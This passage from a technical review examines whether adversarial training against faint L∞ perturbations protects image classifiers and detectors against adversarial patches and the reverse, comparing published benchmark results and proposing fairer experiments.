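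Lunk and colleagues' result is in some tension with the straight line that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found. The ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm measures how widely a gradient is spread, and it hardly varied with training on Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks. The difference may arise because those networks were small, or because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used the gradient of the loss, while Lunk and colleagues use the gradient of the classifier's output. L∞ training may therefore not concentrate gradients much in every setting.

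Sparse gradients may also be spread across the image. The important pixels could lie along an object's outline, where no small square covers many of them. For an attacker who can change any k pixels, the bound from Chiang and colleagues adds up the k largest weights, wherever they are. But a patch has to cover a whole block, including the unimportant pixels in it, so sparsity scores that ignore position can't determine how much a patch attacker gains.

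The loss maps by Croce and Hein do take position into account. On L∞-trained networks, they peak over class-specific features. A concentrated gradient could explain these peaks, but so could the extra term for real photographs, since a patch there hides the evidence for the right label. Comparing each optimized patch with a plain gray square in the same position would help separate the two explanations. Each image and network has its own brightness scale, so the maps show where patches do the most harm but not whether L∞ training made the harm more concentrated.

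### Large changes and nonlinearity

Knowing the exact gradient at the original image would still leave most of a patch's effect unexplained. Suppose a patch fades in gradually on the gray image, with every covered value moving steadily from 0.5 to its final value of 0 or 1. The total increase in loss is the sum of the small increases along the way, each of which depends on the gradient at that point. For a linear score, the gradient is the same throughout, so any effect training has on the gradient near the original image also holds for the finished patch.

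A network's gradient can change at every step between the clean image and the patched one. As the patch fades in, it stays within the L∞ budget for only the first 6.3% of the way on CIFAR-10 and the first 3.1% on ImageNet. L∞ training directly shapes the network's behavior in that stretch. Over the remaining distance, the image may pass through many of the network's linear pieces that no training attack on this image could have reached, and the network's response there depends on how well it generalizes.

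Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, even with PGD training, and that the gap widened as training went on. They suggest that away from the training images, gradients may return toward the large values they had before training. If small gradients carry over only partly to new, unaltered photographs, they may carry over even less to photographs with a high-contrast patch.

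## How the attack and the model change the measured protection

Published tests give very different results for how well L∞-trained ResNet-50 networks resist patches. Croce and Hein measured 14.5% accuracy with patches covering 0.5% of the image. Three such networks kept between 38.5% and 49.5% accuracy against *ImageNet-Patch*, a ready-made set of patches by Pintor and colleagues, although its patches cover ten times that area. The main reason is probably the attack, though the networks also differ. Croce and Hein optimized a patch for each image with full access to the network under test, whereas Pintor and colleagues reused ten patches made on other networks.

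### Patches made on other networks

Pintor and colleagues wanted a quick test that needs no new optimization for each model. They took three older convolutional networks, AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet, and chose ten target classes, such as "banana" and "cellular phone". They made one patch for each class:

1. Start with a 50×50-pixel square of random values.
2. Paste it onto 20 photographs from other classes, rotated by up to 22.5 degrees and shifted by up to 68 pixels from the center along each axis.
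3. Add up the losses of the three networks, counting the target class as the right answer.
4. Change the patch's pixels to lower that total, and repeat for 5,000 rounds.

They then pasted each patch, at random angles and positions, onto the 5,000 ImageNet photographs that RobustBench uses, and tested 127 networks on the resulting images. They give detailed scores for 15 of these networks, including three ordinary networks that were not used to make the patches and three adversarially trained ResNet-50s from RobustBench. The RobustBench model list on PyPI, the Python package index, lists all three ResNet-50s as L∞-trained with a budget of 4/255. It has no L2 list for ImageNet, so the comparison does not cover L2 training.

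| Network | No patch | With patch | Points lost | Share of accuracy kept | Pushed into target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ordinary | 69.7% | 46.9% | 22.8 | 67% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet, ordinary | 73.7% | 54.1% | 19.6 | 73% | 1.7% |
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 41.2% | 28.4 | 59% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50 A, L∞-trained | 62.5% | 49.5% | 13.0 | 79% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50 B, L∞-trained | 64.1% | 48.6% | 15.5 | 76% | 0.3% |
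| ResNet-50 C, L∞-trained | 53.5% | 38.5% | 15.0 | 72% | 0.3% |

Whether L∞ training appears to help depends on how protection is measured. Every L∞-trained network lost fewer points of accuracy to the patch than every ordinary one. But L∞ training had already lowered accuracy on clean pictures, so these networks started 11 points behind, and their smaller losses only brought them roughly level. With a patch, they average 45.5% accuracy, compared with 47.4% for the ordinary networks. The share of accuracy kept favors L∞ training on average, though MobileNet, an ordinary network, kept slightly more than the weakest L∞-trained one.

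In the last column, L∞ training looks like a nearly complete defense. The patches pushed at most one picture in 200 into the attacker's chosen class on the L∞-trained networks, compared with about one in ten on GoogLeNet and Inception.

All of these readings are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. A camera operator needs to know the final accuracy. A researcher studying whether robustness to faint changes carries over to patches has more use for the loss in accuracy, ideally compared with that of an ordinary network of the same design. Forced misclassification matters to an attacker who wants to impersonate someone, but much less to one who only wants to go unrecognized.

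### Missing the target is not resisting the attack

The L∞-trained networks lost at least 13 points of accuracy, and images newly misclassified as the target class account for at most half a point of that loss. Nearly all the new errors were therefore other wrong labels. This was also true of MobileNet, which has no defense. It lost 19.6 points, but the patches produced the target label on only 1.7% of images. A low rate of misclassification as the target class is therefore weak evidence of robustness, at least when the patches come from other networks.

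The patches pulled the L∞-trained networks less toward the target. With a patch added, the target class ranked in the top ten for 48% of pictures on GoogLeNet, 43% on Inception and 14% on MobileNet, but only 3% to 5% on the L∞-trained networks. One explanation is that L∞ training removes the weakness these patches exploit. Another is that L∞-trained networks rely on different features, so a patch must be made on such a network to steer it. All three networks used to make the patches had ordinary training, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

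Pintor and colleagues optimized the patches only to produce the target class, so the drop in accuracy is a side effect. An attacker who didn't care which wrong label the model chose would optimize for errors directly and presumably cause more of them.

Some of the errors may have little to do with the patch's pattern, since any square pasted near the middle of a photograph can hide part of the object. Pintor and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the 127 networks with random patches. Accuracy under random patches was a nearly linear function of accuracy on clean pictures. The relation was looser under the optimized patches, and the adversarially trained networks lay above the line, meaning they kept more accuracy than their clean accuracy would predict. This is better evidence for partial protection than any column in the table, because it accounts for the lower clean accuracy of L∞-trained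 networks.

Results with printed patches depend even more on the choice of score. For the published version of *ImageNet-Patch*, the researchers printed the ten patches, placed them on a joystick, a sandal and a lemon, and took 90 photographs. The three L∞-trained networks classified 30, 39 and 28 of the 90 correctly without patches, and 20, 19 and 7 with them. The ordinary networks fell from 38, 71 and 65 correct to 28, 31 and 12. The paper describes the printed patches as having "little-to-none efficacy" against the L∞-trained networks. The patches did force misclassification in just two to four photographs per L∞-trained network, but those networks lost between a third and three quarters of their correct answers. With only three objects, a network's score depends heavily on whether it recognizes the joystick, so these figures can't support a precise comparison.

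### How much transfer can distort

Pintor and colleagues acknowledge their method's main limitation, which is that it "only provides an approximated evaluation of adversarial robustness". Direct attacks on each model would measure robustness more accurately. They present the method as a first step for picking out promising defenses.

Transferred patches can change the ranking of models. In Li and colleagues' tests of their composite-trained person detectors, FCOS scored an AP50 of 58.0 against a patch optimized for it, but about 80 against patches optimized for the other two detectors. Faster R-CNN scored 77.6 against its own patch and 80.7 and 83.1 against the others. The two detectors look about equally robust against transferred patches, but they are almost 20 points apart in the white-box test.

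A transfer test can also be an unequal comparison if the patches were optimized for one of the models being compared. Li and colleagues made patches on an ordinary Faster R-CNN with two further attacks, and the ordinary detector's AP50 under these was 31.7 and 54.4. Composite training raised the scores to 90.9 and 86.3, but part of that improvement arises because the patches were optimized for the ordinary detector and not for the composite-trained one. ImageNet-Patch has a milder form of the same problem. None of the six networks in the table was used to make the patches, but the ordinary ones probably resemble the source networks more than the L∞-trained ones do.

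Patches seem to do much more damage to networks similar to the ones they were made on. One of the other networks in the detailed comparison, designed to be less sensitive to small shifts of the image, fell from 56.6% to 19.1%. Its clean accuracy almost equals AlexNet's 56.2%, and it is probably a modified AlexNet, which would explain why patches made partly on AlexNet worked so well against it. Two networks trained on far more images, but not adversarially, lost only 8.7 and 6.4 points and ended at 72.6% and 77.4%. On this benchmark, extra data looks like a better defense against patches than L∞ training. That conclusion might not hold in a white-box test, since every ordinary network that Croce and Hein attacked directly fell below 5%.

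Transfer changes which attack looks more dangerous. On the PyPI list, ResNet-50 B keeps 35.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks and 48.6% under transferred patches. In Croce and Hein's white-box tests, however, the patch lowered accuracy more than the L∞ attack did.

### A stronger search

Croce and Hein showed that weak attacks had also made ordinary networks look more robust than they were in white-box tests. Their method briefly searches 365 positions, then concentrates on the most promising fifth. At each position, it maximizes the margin loss, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. If a network gives a picture of a dog a score of 7.1 for "dog" and 6.8 for "wolf", the highest-scoring wrong class, the margin is −0.3. The attack succeeds once the margin becomes positive. It uses APGD, a version of PGD that shortens its steps when progress stalls. The first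 steps cover half the range of pixel values, so APGD can try very different patterns before making fine adjustments.

Fu and colleagues had earlier reported that, with ordinary training, the vision transformer DeiT-S kept 6.25% accuracy against patches and ResNet-50 kept 24%. Croce and Hein's attack reduced these figures to 0.0% and 1.2%. The two teams used different test images, so the comparison isn't exact, but that difference is unlikely to explain a fall from 24% to 1.2%.

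Better optimization alone can lower the measured accuracy, as results on DeiT-B, a larger version of DeiT-S, show. Lovisotto and colleagues had reported 13.1% accuracy with the patch fixed in the top left corner. Croce and Hein reduced this to 0% with the patch in the same corner. Because the position was the same, the improvement must come mostly from how they optimized the pattern.

Extra positions made less difference to the L∞-trained networks. With only the positions that match the transformer's grid of squares, accuracy under attack was 24.7% for DeiT-S, 20.4% for XCiT-S and 15.3% for ResNet-50. Adding the positions where a patch overlaps four squares nearly doubled the number of positions but lowered these figures by only about one to three points. Testing a finer grid of positions would probably lower them by a few more points, but this trend gives no reason to expect them to fall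 to the level of ordinary networks.

A higher average loss does not reliably indicate a stronger attack either. On the ordinary DeiT-S, patches that matched the grid reached much higher losses than patches that overlapped four squares, but both reduced accuracy to zero. Once an image is misclassified, raising the loss further does not affect accuracy.

These corrections could reverse a verdict on L∞ training. Under the same strong attack, L∞ training raises the figure for a ResNet-50 by 13 points, to the 14.5% that Croce and Hein measured. Comparing that 14.5% with the old figure of 24% for an ordinary ResNet-50 would make L∞ training appear to lower it by almost ten points.

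The apparent benefit of L∞ training depends on the strength of the attack. L∞-trained networks score lower than standard networks when there is no attack, nearly match them under the transferred patches of ImageNet-Patch, and score clearly higher under white-box patches. Wu and colleagues found a similar reversal in face recognition, where L∞ training was harmful against small universal patches and helpful against large ones. But a patch strong or large enough to defeat every model would bring both scores to zero and hide any difference between the models.

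### Different detectors, different verdicts

Even under white-box attacks, results conflict between models. Li and colleagues found that L∞ training helped Faster R-CNN against every physical attack they tried. Its effect was less consistent for FCOS, a single-stage detector, and for DN-DETR. The table gives AP50 for both.

| Attack | FCOS, ordinary | FCOS, L∞-trained | DN-DETR, ordinary | DN-DETR, L∞-trained |
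|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-specific patches | 17.6 | 26.7 | 7.3 | 32.0 |
| Universal printed-style patch | 53.9 | 29.9 | 2.4 | 23.5 |
| AdvTexture clothing | 0.0 | 30.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| AdvCaT clothing | 0.1 | 17.7 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

Against the printed-style patch, L∞ training almost halves FCOS's score but improves DN-DETR's tenfold. Against the clothing attacks, L∞ training helps FCOS considerably and does nothing for DN-DETR.

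DN-DETR can learn to resist the clothing attacks at least partly, since it scored 16.8 against AdvTexture and 56.8 against AdvCaT after composite training. L∞ training did not produce this resistance.

The reversal on FCOS is harder to explain because the two tests differ in more than whether the patch is image-specific or universal. In the image-specific test, every object in the MS-COCO photographs carried its own small patch, and the score averages over all kinds of object. The other test used one printed-style patch, optimized on a separate set of photographs to hide people, and its score covers only people.

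The ordinary FCOS may also have scored 53.9 because the attack failed to find an effective patch. Under the same attack, the ordinary Faster R-CNN scored 37.3 and the ordinary DN-DETR 2.4, so 53.9 is suspiciously high for a detector with no defense. Running the ordinary FCOS on patches made for the L∞-trained FCOS and for the other detectors would test this with little computation. If any of those patches lowered its score well below 53.9, the original attack was too weak, and the apparent harm from L∞ training would shrink or disappear. Li and colleagues exchanged patches only between the composite-trained detectors.

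The comparison doesn't isolate L∞ training either. Li and colleagues downloaded the ordinary detectors from a public library, while the L∞-trained ones started from an adversarially trained backbone. They also don't report scores without an attack for FCOS and DN-DETR, so it's unclear whether the L∞-trained FCOS is weak against the patch or finds fewer people even without one. L∞ training hardly changed Faster R-CNN's score on clean photographs of people, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

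### A test that could settle the question

No published experiment combines everything needed to compare these results fairly. Croce and Hein used strong white-box patches and matched network designs, but they tested only one patch size and didn't measure forced misclassification. Their ordinary and L∞-trained networks also came from different sources, so their training probably differed in more than the use of L∞ attacks. Pintor and colleagues measured both accuracy and forced misclassification, but they used transferred patches of only one size.

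A better test would train an ordinary and an L∞-trained version of several network designs, with the same data and schedule for both versions of each design. Adding L2-trained versions would fill another gap. The attacker would have full access to every network and use patches covering, say, 0.5%, 2% and 5% of the picture. Each picture would need two attacks, one aiming for any error and one for a chosen class, because a patch optimized for one goal understates what an attacker could do with the other. Random squares in the same positions would show how much of the damage comes from covering the object.

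Comparing ordinary and L∞-trained versions of three designs at three patch sizes is computationally feasible. Croce and Hein's search takes about 42,000 steps per picture, or 42 million for 1,000 pictures. The full comparison would need about 760 million steps for the attack that aims for any error, less than twice what the same search would need for the ten networks Croce and Hein tested. Adding the attack on a chosen class would roughly double the total.

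If the L∞-trained networks kept a large accuracy lead under 5% patches, the case for partial protection would extend to the patch sizes behind much of Wu and colleagues' criticism. If that lead vanished but patches still rarely forced the attacker's chosen class, L∞ training would be useful against impersonation and nearly useless against an attacker who wants to avoid recognition. If white-box patches forced the chosen class about as often on both kinds of network, the very low rates in ImageNet-Patch would reflect where the patches came from rather than how the networks were trained.

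## Whether patch training protects against Lp attacks

Researchers have tested patch-trained models against Lp attacks far less than they have tested Lp-trained models against patches. Most studies of patch training attack the model only with patches. Two experiments, one on still images and one on video, ran L∞ attacks on models trained against occlusions, but both used short PGD attacks, which may overstate robustness. Any other conclusion about patch-trained models under Lp attack is an inference from how the training works and how it affects clean accuracy.

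### Occlusion-trained classifiers under L∞ attack

Wu and colleagues ran this test on their face and traffic sign networks, although they had not designed occlusion training to stop L∞ attacks. They attacked four occlusion-trained versions of each network with 20 steps of PGD. The versions differed in the shape of the training rectangle and the method used to search for its position. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four versions.

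| L∞ budget | Faces, undefended | Faces, occlusion-trained | Signs, undefended | Signs, occlusion-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99% | 97–99% | 99% | 93–96% |
| 2/255 | 44% | 33–41% | 90% | 90–92% |
| 4/255 | 2% | 0–3% | 62% | 77–80% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 39–47% |
| 16/255 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 6–8% |

On faces, occlusion training didn't help. At 2/255, the two versions trained on square occlusions did 8 and 11 points worse than the undefended network, and at 8/255 no network classified any face correctly.

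On signs, by contrast, occlusion training raised accuracy at 8/255 by 14 to 22 points, although it had lowered accuracy on clean signs. Wu and colleagues conclude that occlusion training is largely unhelpful against L∞ attacks, which fits the results on faces but not those on signs at 4/255 and 8/255. They argue that occlusion training assumes an attacker who changes about 5% of the scene, whereas an L∞ attacker changes every pixel. That would explain why the training might fail, but not why it raised accuracy on signs.

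Part of the gain may not be real, because 20 steps is a short attack. Longer attacks removed much of the apparent robustness of one patch-trained model by Rao and colleagues, and could do the same here. In any case, the gain nearly disappears at 16/255, where the L∞-trained sign network kept 54% accuracy.

Wu and colleagues also tried an L0 attack from 2015 that changes the most influential pixels one after another. Occlusion training improved robustness to this attack on both tasks, which is less surprising because a patch is a kind of L0 attack.

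### Action videos

Lo and Patel provide the only other direct test, in the same study that introduced MultiBN. They used UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 clips showing 101 kinds of action, and trained one video network separately against each of four attacks:

- an L∞ attack with a budget of 4/255;
- an attack that sets 100 randomly chosen pixels in each frame to any value, which is a simple kind of L0 attack;
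- a 30×30 rectangle at a random place in each frame;
- an adversarial frame ten pixels wide around the edge.

Each attack ran for five steps. The video frames measured 112×112 pixels, so the attacks covered very different shares of the picture.

| Training attack | Share of pixels changed | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, L∞ attack | Accuracy, scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.0% | 3.3% | 8.4% |
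| L∞ | 100% | 78.6% | 49.0% | 67.1% |
| Scattered pixels | 0.8% | 83.5% | 36.9% | 69.5% |
| Rectangle | 7% | 82.6% | 12.5% | 17.6% |
| Adversarial frame | 33% | 84.6% | 7.1% | 12.2% |

Training on rectangles raised accuracy under the L∞ attack by nine points, and training on frames raised it by four, but both networks remained far less accurate than the L∞-trained one. Even these small gains are uncertain, because a second undefended network, of a different design, kept 11.5% accuracy under the same attack. The choice of network therefore matters about as much as training on rectangles. A longer attack might well bring all of these figures close to zero.

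In this table, training on scattered pixels gave three quarters of the L∞ accuracy that L∞ training gave, which is surprising because the pixels' values had no limit, just like those in a patch. Extreme pixel values therefore can't be what stops patch training from protecting against L∞ attacks. Unlike the rectangular patch, the scattered attack reaches all parts of the image and makes a much smaller total change.

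### Training on patches that search for a position

Rao and colleagues give the clearest account of what patch training does for a classifier, though they ran no Lp attacks. Their attack searches for the patch's content and its position together:

1. Place an 8×8 square of random values somewhere outside the central 10×10 pixels of the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss and move every value in the square one step in the direction that raises the loss, keeping it within the valid range.
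3. Try moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and keep the move that raises the loss most. If no move raises it, leave the patch in place.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and return the patch that produced the highest loss along the way.

A version that needs less computation tries only one random direction in step 3. Training used 25 rounds of this search for each attacked image. The test was much harder because the attacker had 30 attempts of 100 rounds and three of 1,000 rounds on each image, and needed only one to succeed.

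The table shows error rates under the attack that tries all four directions, for CIFAR-10 and for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean error | CIFAR-10, robust error | GTSRB, clean error | GTSRB, robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.7% | 100.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% |
| Patches of random values | 9.1% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 79.9% |
| Adversarial, fixed position | 10.1% | 85.1% | 2.1% | 93.9% |
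| Adversarial, random position | 9.1% | 63.3% | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial, one direction tried | 8.7% | 62.8% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| Adversarial, four directions tried | 8.8% | 45.1% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

Training on patches of random values made the CIFAR-10 network barely more robust, so covering part of the image is not enough and the network has to train on optimized patches. A network trained on patches in one corner also failed when the patch moved.

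Searching for a position may matter less than the table suggests. Trying four directions takes five times as many passes through the network as leaving the patch in place. When Rao and colleagues instead used some extra computation on the pattern, with 50 rounds at random positions, robust error on CIFAR-10 fell to 35.7%, lower than any figure in the table. On GTSRB, the same change didn't help, and the position search remained clearly better.

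### Far from clean images

On CIFAR-10, the strongest patch training in the table cut robust error by more than half and slightly lowered clean error. Rao and colleagues suggest that this is because patched images are "far away" from clean ones. If each image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, an 8×8 patch moves a gray CIFAR-10 image 14 times as far as the usual L2 budget allows. A flexible network could learn to classify patched images correctly without changing its answers near the clean images.

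Ordinary networks are highly vulnerable to the faint changes used in Lp attacks. If patch training doesn't change how a network behaves near each clean image, the patch-trained network will be just as vulnerable.

But Rao and colleagues' explanation only makes continued weakness to Lp attacks plausible, without implying it. It concerns the labels a network gives to clean images, not how quickly the loss rises around them, and a network could keep all those labels while becoming less sensitive to small changes. They also suggest that patch training has a regularizing effect, meaning that it discourages overfitting. Such an effect would have to change something near the clean images, or clean error couldn't improve.

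A patch's values may barely differ from the original pixels, so a model that resisted every patch would also resist every faint change confined to a patch-sized square. It might still fail against a faint change to the whole image, because many small effects can add up. For a linear classifier on small images, resisting patches in every position nearly guarantees resistance at the usual L∞ budget, but Rao and colleagues never let a patch touch the central 10×10 pixels. A linear classifier that used only those pixels would be immune to all their patches and could still fail completely under an L∞ attack.

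Lo and Patel's results give the distance idea some support. On a gray video frame, the L∞ attack has an L2 size of about 3, the scattered pixels about 9, the rectangle 26 and the adversarial frame 55. Accuracy against the L∞ attack falls in the same order, from 49.0% for the network trained on that attack to 36.9%, 12.5% and 7.1% for the networks trained on the others. With only four kinds of attack, this could be a coincidence, and the first two networks may have done best because their training attacks spread the change across the picture. Still, the rectangle-trained network did somewhat better than the undefended one, as did the occlusion-trained sign networks. If those gains are real, training on images far from clean ones also affects how a network handles images close to them, at least slightly.

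### The cost in clean accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether patch training lowers clean accuracy as L∞ training usually does. In their survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) argue that it does, because patched images differ so much from natural ones that they shift the boundary between classes. In the same section, they describe Rao and colleagues' method as improving robustness without reducing accuracy. Rao and colleagues also start from the premise that patched images are unlike clean ones, but draw the opposite conclusion about accuracy from it.

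Measurements support neither conclusion as a general rule.

| Experiment | Training patches | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, patch-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | Universal, 24×24 | 55% | 59% |
| Rao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8×8, outside the center | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| *Sparse-PGD*, ImageNet-100 | 14×14, anywhere | 83.0% | 80.0% |
| *Sparse-PGD*, CIFAR-10 | 5×5, anywhere | 93.9% | 89.5% |
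| Lo and Patel, UCF-101 | 30×30, random position | 89.0% | 82.6% |

Covering part of the image during training doesn't seem to lower accuracy on clean images by itself. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020), which defends against patches by hiding regions of the image, trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without occluded images, and both kinds averaged 92.5% accuracy on clean images.

Several training details could explain the differences in the table. Rao and colleagues mixed clean images into each batch and kept patches away from the image center, and they report that accuracy dropped significantly when they allowed patches there. *Sparse-PGD* allowed patches anywhere, and on CIFAR-10 it used TRADES, a training objective that trades clean accuracy against robustness. Neither detail explains the gain on Tiny ImageNet, where Metzen and colleagues trained only on patched images and put many patches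 near the middle. They credit reduced overfitting, which makes sense for a network that reached only 55% with ordinary training. Their patches were also universal, and so presumably weaker than patches made for each image. Even on Tiny ImageNet, the gain depended on the method, since an earlier defense that trains against one constantly updated patch lowered clean accuracy to 49%.

In studies that measure both, patch training seems to lower clean accuracy less than L∞ training does, though not always. In Lo and Patel's tests, L∞ training lowered it by 10.4 points, compared with 6.4 for training on rectangles and 4.4 for training on adversarial frames. *Sparse-PGD* lists clean accuracies of 84.6% and 87.4% for two L∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks, and 87.9% to 89.5% for its patch-trained networks of about the same size. In Li and Ji's ImageNet tests, however, the two kinds of training left about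 the same clean accuracy.

Training for a provable guarantee against patches lowers clean accuracy much more. Chiang and colleagues trained networks so that resistance to every 5×5 patch at every position could be proved. Their largest CIFAR-10 network had 47.8% clean accuracy, compared with about 89% for the same design normally. Most of that loss probably comes from the method of proof, which uses loose bounds on what each layer can output. They cite a network with a comparable guarantee against L∞ attacks that had 34.0% clean accuracy. The patch guarantee does not cover faint changes to the whole picture, and their main experiments include no L∞ attack on these networks.

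Unchanged clean accuracy is a weak hint about Lp robustness. CIFAR-10 networks that resist L∞ attacks at 8/255 usually lose several points of accuracy on clean images, so a patch-trained network that loses none has probably not become robust at that budget. It could still have become somewhat more resistant to much smaller changes.

### Is the failure symmetric?

Only Lo and Patel measured how well protection transfers in both directions with the same network, data and number of attack steps. Training on rectangles improved accuracy against L∞ attacks about a fifth as much as L∞ training did. L∞ training raised accuracy against rectangles from 0.5% to 5.0%, about a fifteenth of the gain from training on rectangles. Protection transferred poorly both ways, though slightly better from patches to L∞ attacks.

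On still images, neither Lp training nor patch training consistently transfers better to the other kind of attack. On Wu and colleagues' face networks, occlusion training did not protect against L∞ attacks, and L∞ training had mixed effects against universal patches. On traffic signs, each kind of training gave some protection against the other attack. For ImageNet, nobody seems to have tested patch-trained models against Lp attacks and published the results, as a counterpart to Croce and Hein's white-box patch tests.

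The missing experiment is a strong Lp attack on a classifier that was successfully patch-trained. It wouldn't be hard to run, because Rao and colleagues released their code and their CIFAR-10 network is small. A researcher could train copies of the network with ordinary, patch and L∞ training, then attack each one with AutoAttack under L∞ and L2. The budgets should start well below the usual ones, at perhaps 1/255 for L∞, because at 8/255 the ordinary and patch-trained networks may both have zero accuracy, which would hide any difference between them. Another copy should be trained on patches that can also cover the center of the image, to test whether keeping patches out of that region makes the network more vulnerable to faint attacks.

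Recent work has not fully tested whether patch training protects against Lp attacks. *IPG* tested its patch-trained detector with random noise added to the patches, which is a much weaker test than an L∞ attack. Adding patches to the 21 attacks that Wang and colleagues compared would measure both how well patch training protects against Lp attacks and how well Lp training protects against patches. Based on existing results, a patch-trained CIFAR-10 network would probably be more accurate than an ordinary one at the smallest perturbation budgets but lose most of its accuracy by 8/255.

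## Whether robustness reaches attacks absent from training

Lp training gives incomplete protection against patches, and it is even less certain how well patch training protects against Lp attacks. Both results could follow from a general rule that robustness transfers poorly to attacks left out of training. Or patches could be an extreme case, because they change pixel values far more than Lp attacks do. Comparing patches with other attacks that Lp-trained models were not trained on would help show which explanation is right. Researchers have run many such tests with warped, recolored and snow-covered images, but very few with patches or anything like them.

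### Teaching a model to be unsure

The closest test uses adversarial frames and comes from *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020). They suspect that standard adversarial training generalizes badly because of the labels it uses. The training attack may move an image to the edge of the perturbation budget, and the model must still give the right label with high confidence. Just past that edge, training does not constrain the model, and attacks often succeed. High confidence is also hard to extend sensibly beyond the budget, because an image far enough from the original may show something else, while low confidence is reasonable almost anywhere.

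Their method therefore changes the label attached to each attacked image. For a change δ within the budget and K classes, the model learns to output

λ × (the correct label) + (1 − λ) × (probability 1/K for every class), where λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)^10.

The training attack searches for the change to an image that makes the model most confident in a wrong label. With ten classes, the target probability for the right class is 100% on a clean image, 41% when the change uses a tenth of the budget, and barely above 10% at half the budget. Half of each batch is clean images, which keeps the model confident about ordinary pictures.

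The model rejects any image if its highest class probability falls below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the model rejects at most 1% of the clean images it would have classified correctly, and they let every competing model reject images by the same rule. Robust error then counts wrong answers only among images that an attacker can get past the threshold. This measure suits a system that can respond to a rejection by keeping a door closed or asking a person to look. It understates the risk when the attacker only wants to go unrecognized, because a rejection may serve that attacker as well as a wrong label.

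### Frames on three small datasets

Stutz and colleagues trained networks only on L∞ attacks and tested them on other attacks, including frames. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the frame was three pixels wide and covered 34% of the image. On MNIST it was two pixels wide and covered 27%. The table gives robust error, so lower is better.

| Training | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
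|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 78.7% | 96.7% |
| L∞ | 62.3% | 26.0% | 79.6% |
| L∞, with TRADES | 0.2% | – | 72.1% |
| L∞, L2 and L1 | 8.8% | – | 82.6% |
| Ordinary, with LID detector | – | 89.8% | 66.1% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 0.2% | 3.7% | 66.1% |

On CIFAR-10, L∞ training lowered the error by 17 points, and adding two more norms did not lower it further. The three-norm network, trained with multi steepest descent, had an error three points higher than the L∞-trained one, but this difference means little because the architectures differ and each figure comes from only 1,000 images. On MNIST, the extra norms may not explain the large apparent improvement, because the architectures differ there too and the TRADES network reached 0.2% error after training on L∞ attacks alone.

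Every method tested on both datasets did better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a black background, so a two-pixel frame covers almost none of the digit, and a network can learn to ignore the edge. The 0.2% on MNIST is therefore poor evidence about photographs. Even CIFAR-10 may be too easy a test. Croce and Hein attacked L∞-trained ImageNet networks that had no reject option, and these networks misclassified 74% to 81% of pictures when a frame covered less than 4% of the area.

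Under adversarial frame attacks on CIFAR-10, the calibrated network's error is 13.5 points lower than the L∞-trained network's, but most of that gap exists before any attack. With rejection allowed, the calibrated network misclassifies 6.7% of clean images and the L∞-trained one 18.3%. The frame adds about 59 points of error to the first and 61 to the second. On SVHN, calibrated training does seem to improve robustness to frames, since the attack adds less than two points of error for the calibrated network and 21 for the L∞-trained one.

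LID, which tries to detect attacked inputs, tied with calibrated training on CIFAR-10. Its score is probably too good, because Stutz and colleagues did not design an attack against the detector itself. On SVHN, LID did worse than an ordinary network that rejects low-confidence images.

Calibrated training had a much larger lead against unseen L0, L1 and L2 attacks on CIFAR-10. When the attacker could change any ten pixels, its robust error was 23.0%, compared with 72.3% for standard L∞ training. Under L2 attacks with a budget of 2, the errors were 52.2% and 98.3%. A frame, by contrast, lets the attacker set 348 pixels freely, which may be enough to draw something the network recognizes with confidence. Calibrated training did worse than standard L∞ training under the L∞ attack used in training, with an error of 68.4% compared with 59.9%. It also did not help against unseen L∞ attacks of twice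 that size, with an error of 92.4% compared with 90.3%.

In these results, the L∞-trained network had a higher error under L2 attacks, L1 attacks, and L∞ attacks with twice the training budget than under frames, so frames don't look like an extreme case. But the budgets for those other attacks were large. Stutz and colleagues also did not test patches, which, unlike frames, can be placed over the object.

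### Five attack types and a range of sizes

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran a broader comparison that did not include patches. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100 against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, an attack on the picture's JPEG-compressed form, and an "elastic" attack that warps the picture. They then tested the networks against 32 attacks, using six or seven sizes of each type.

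Training against strong elastic attacks raised accuracy under those attacks and lowered it under the other four types. L2 training protected slightly less than L∞ training against L∞ attacks and more against all the others. Poor transfer therefore also occurs with attacks other than patches and with training that doesn't use Lp norms.

Kang and colleagues also warn that testing at a single attack size can mislead, because a network may seem to resist an unfamiliar attack at a small size and fail completely at a larger one. Li and Ji's L∞-trained ImageNet network showed the same pattern, losing most of its remaining accuracy when the patches grew from 2% to 5% of the picture.

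The group then built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA, for "unforeseen attacks". In the first version, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, the attacks are L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise, a pattern of stripes. A model's score on one attack is

100 × (its accuracy, summed over six attack sizes) / (the best accuracy of networks trained on that attack, summed over the same sizes).

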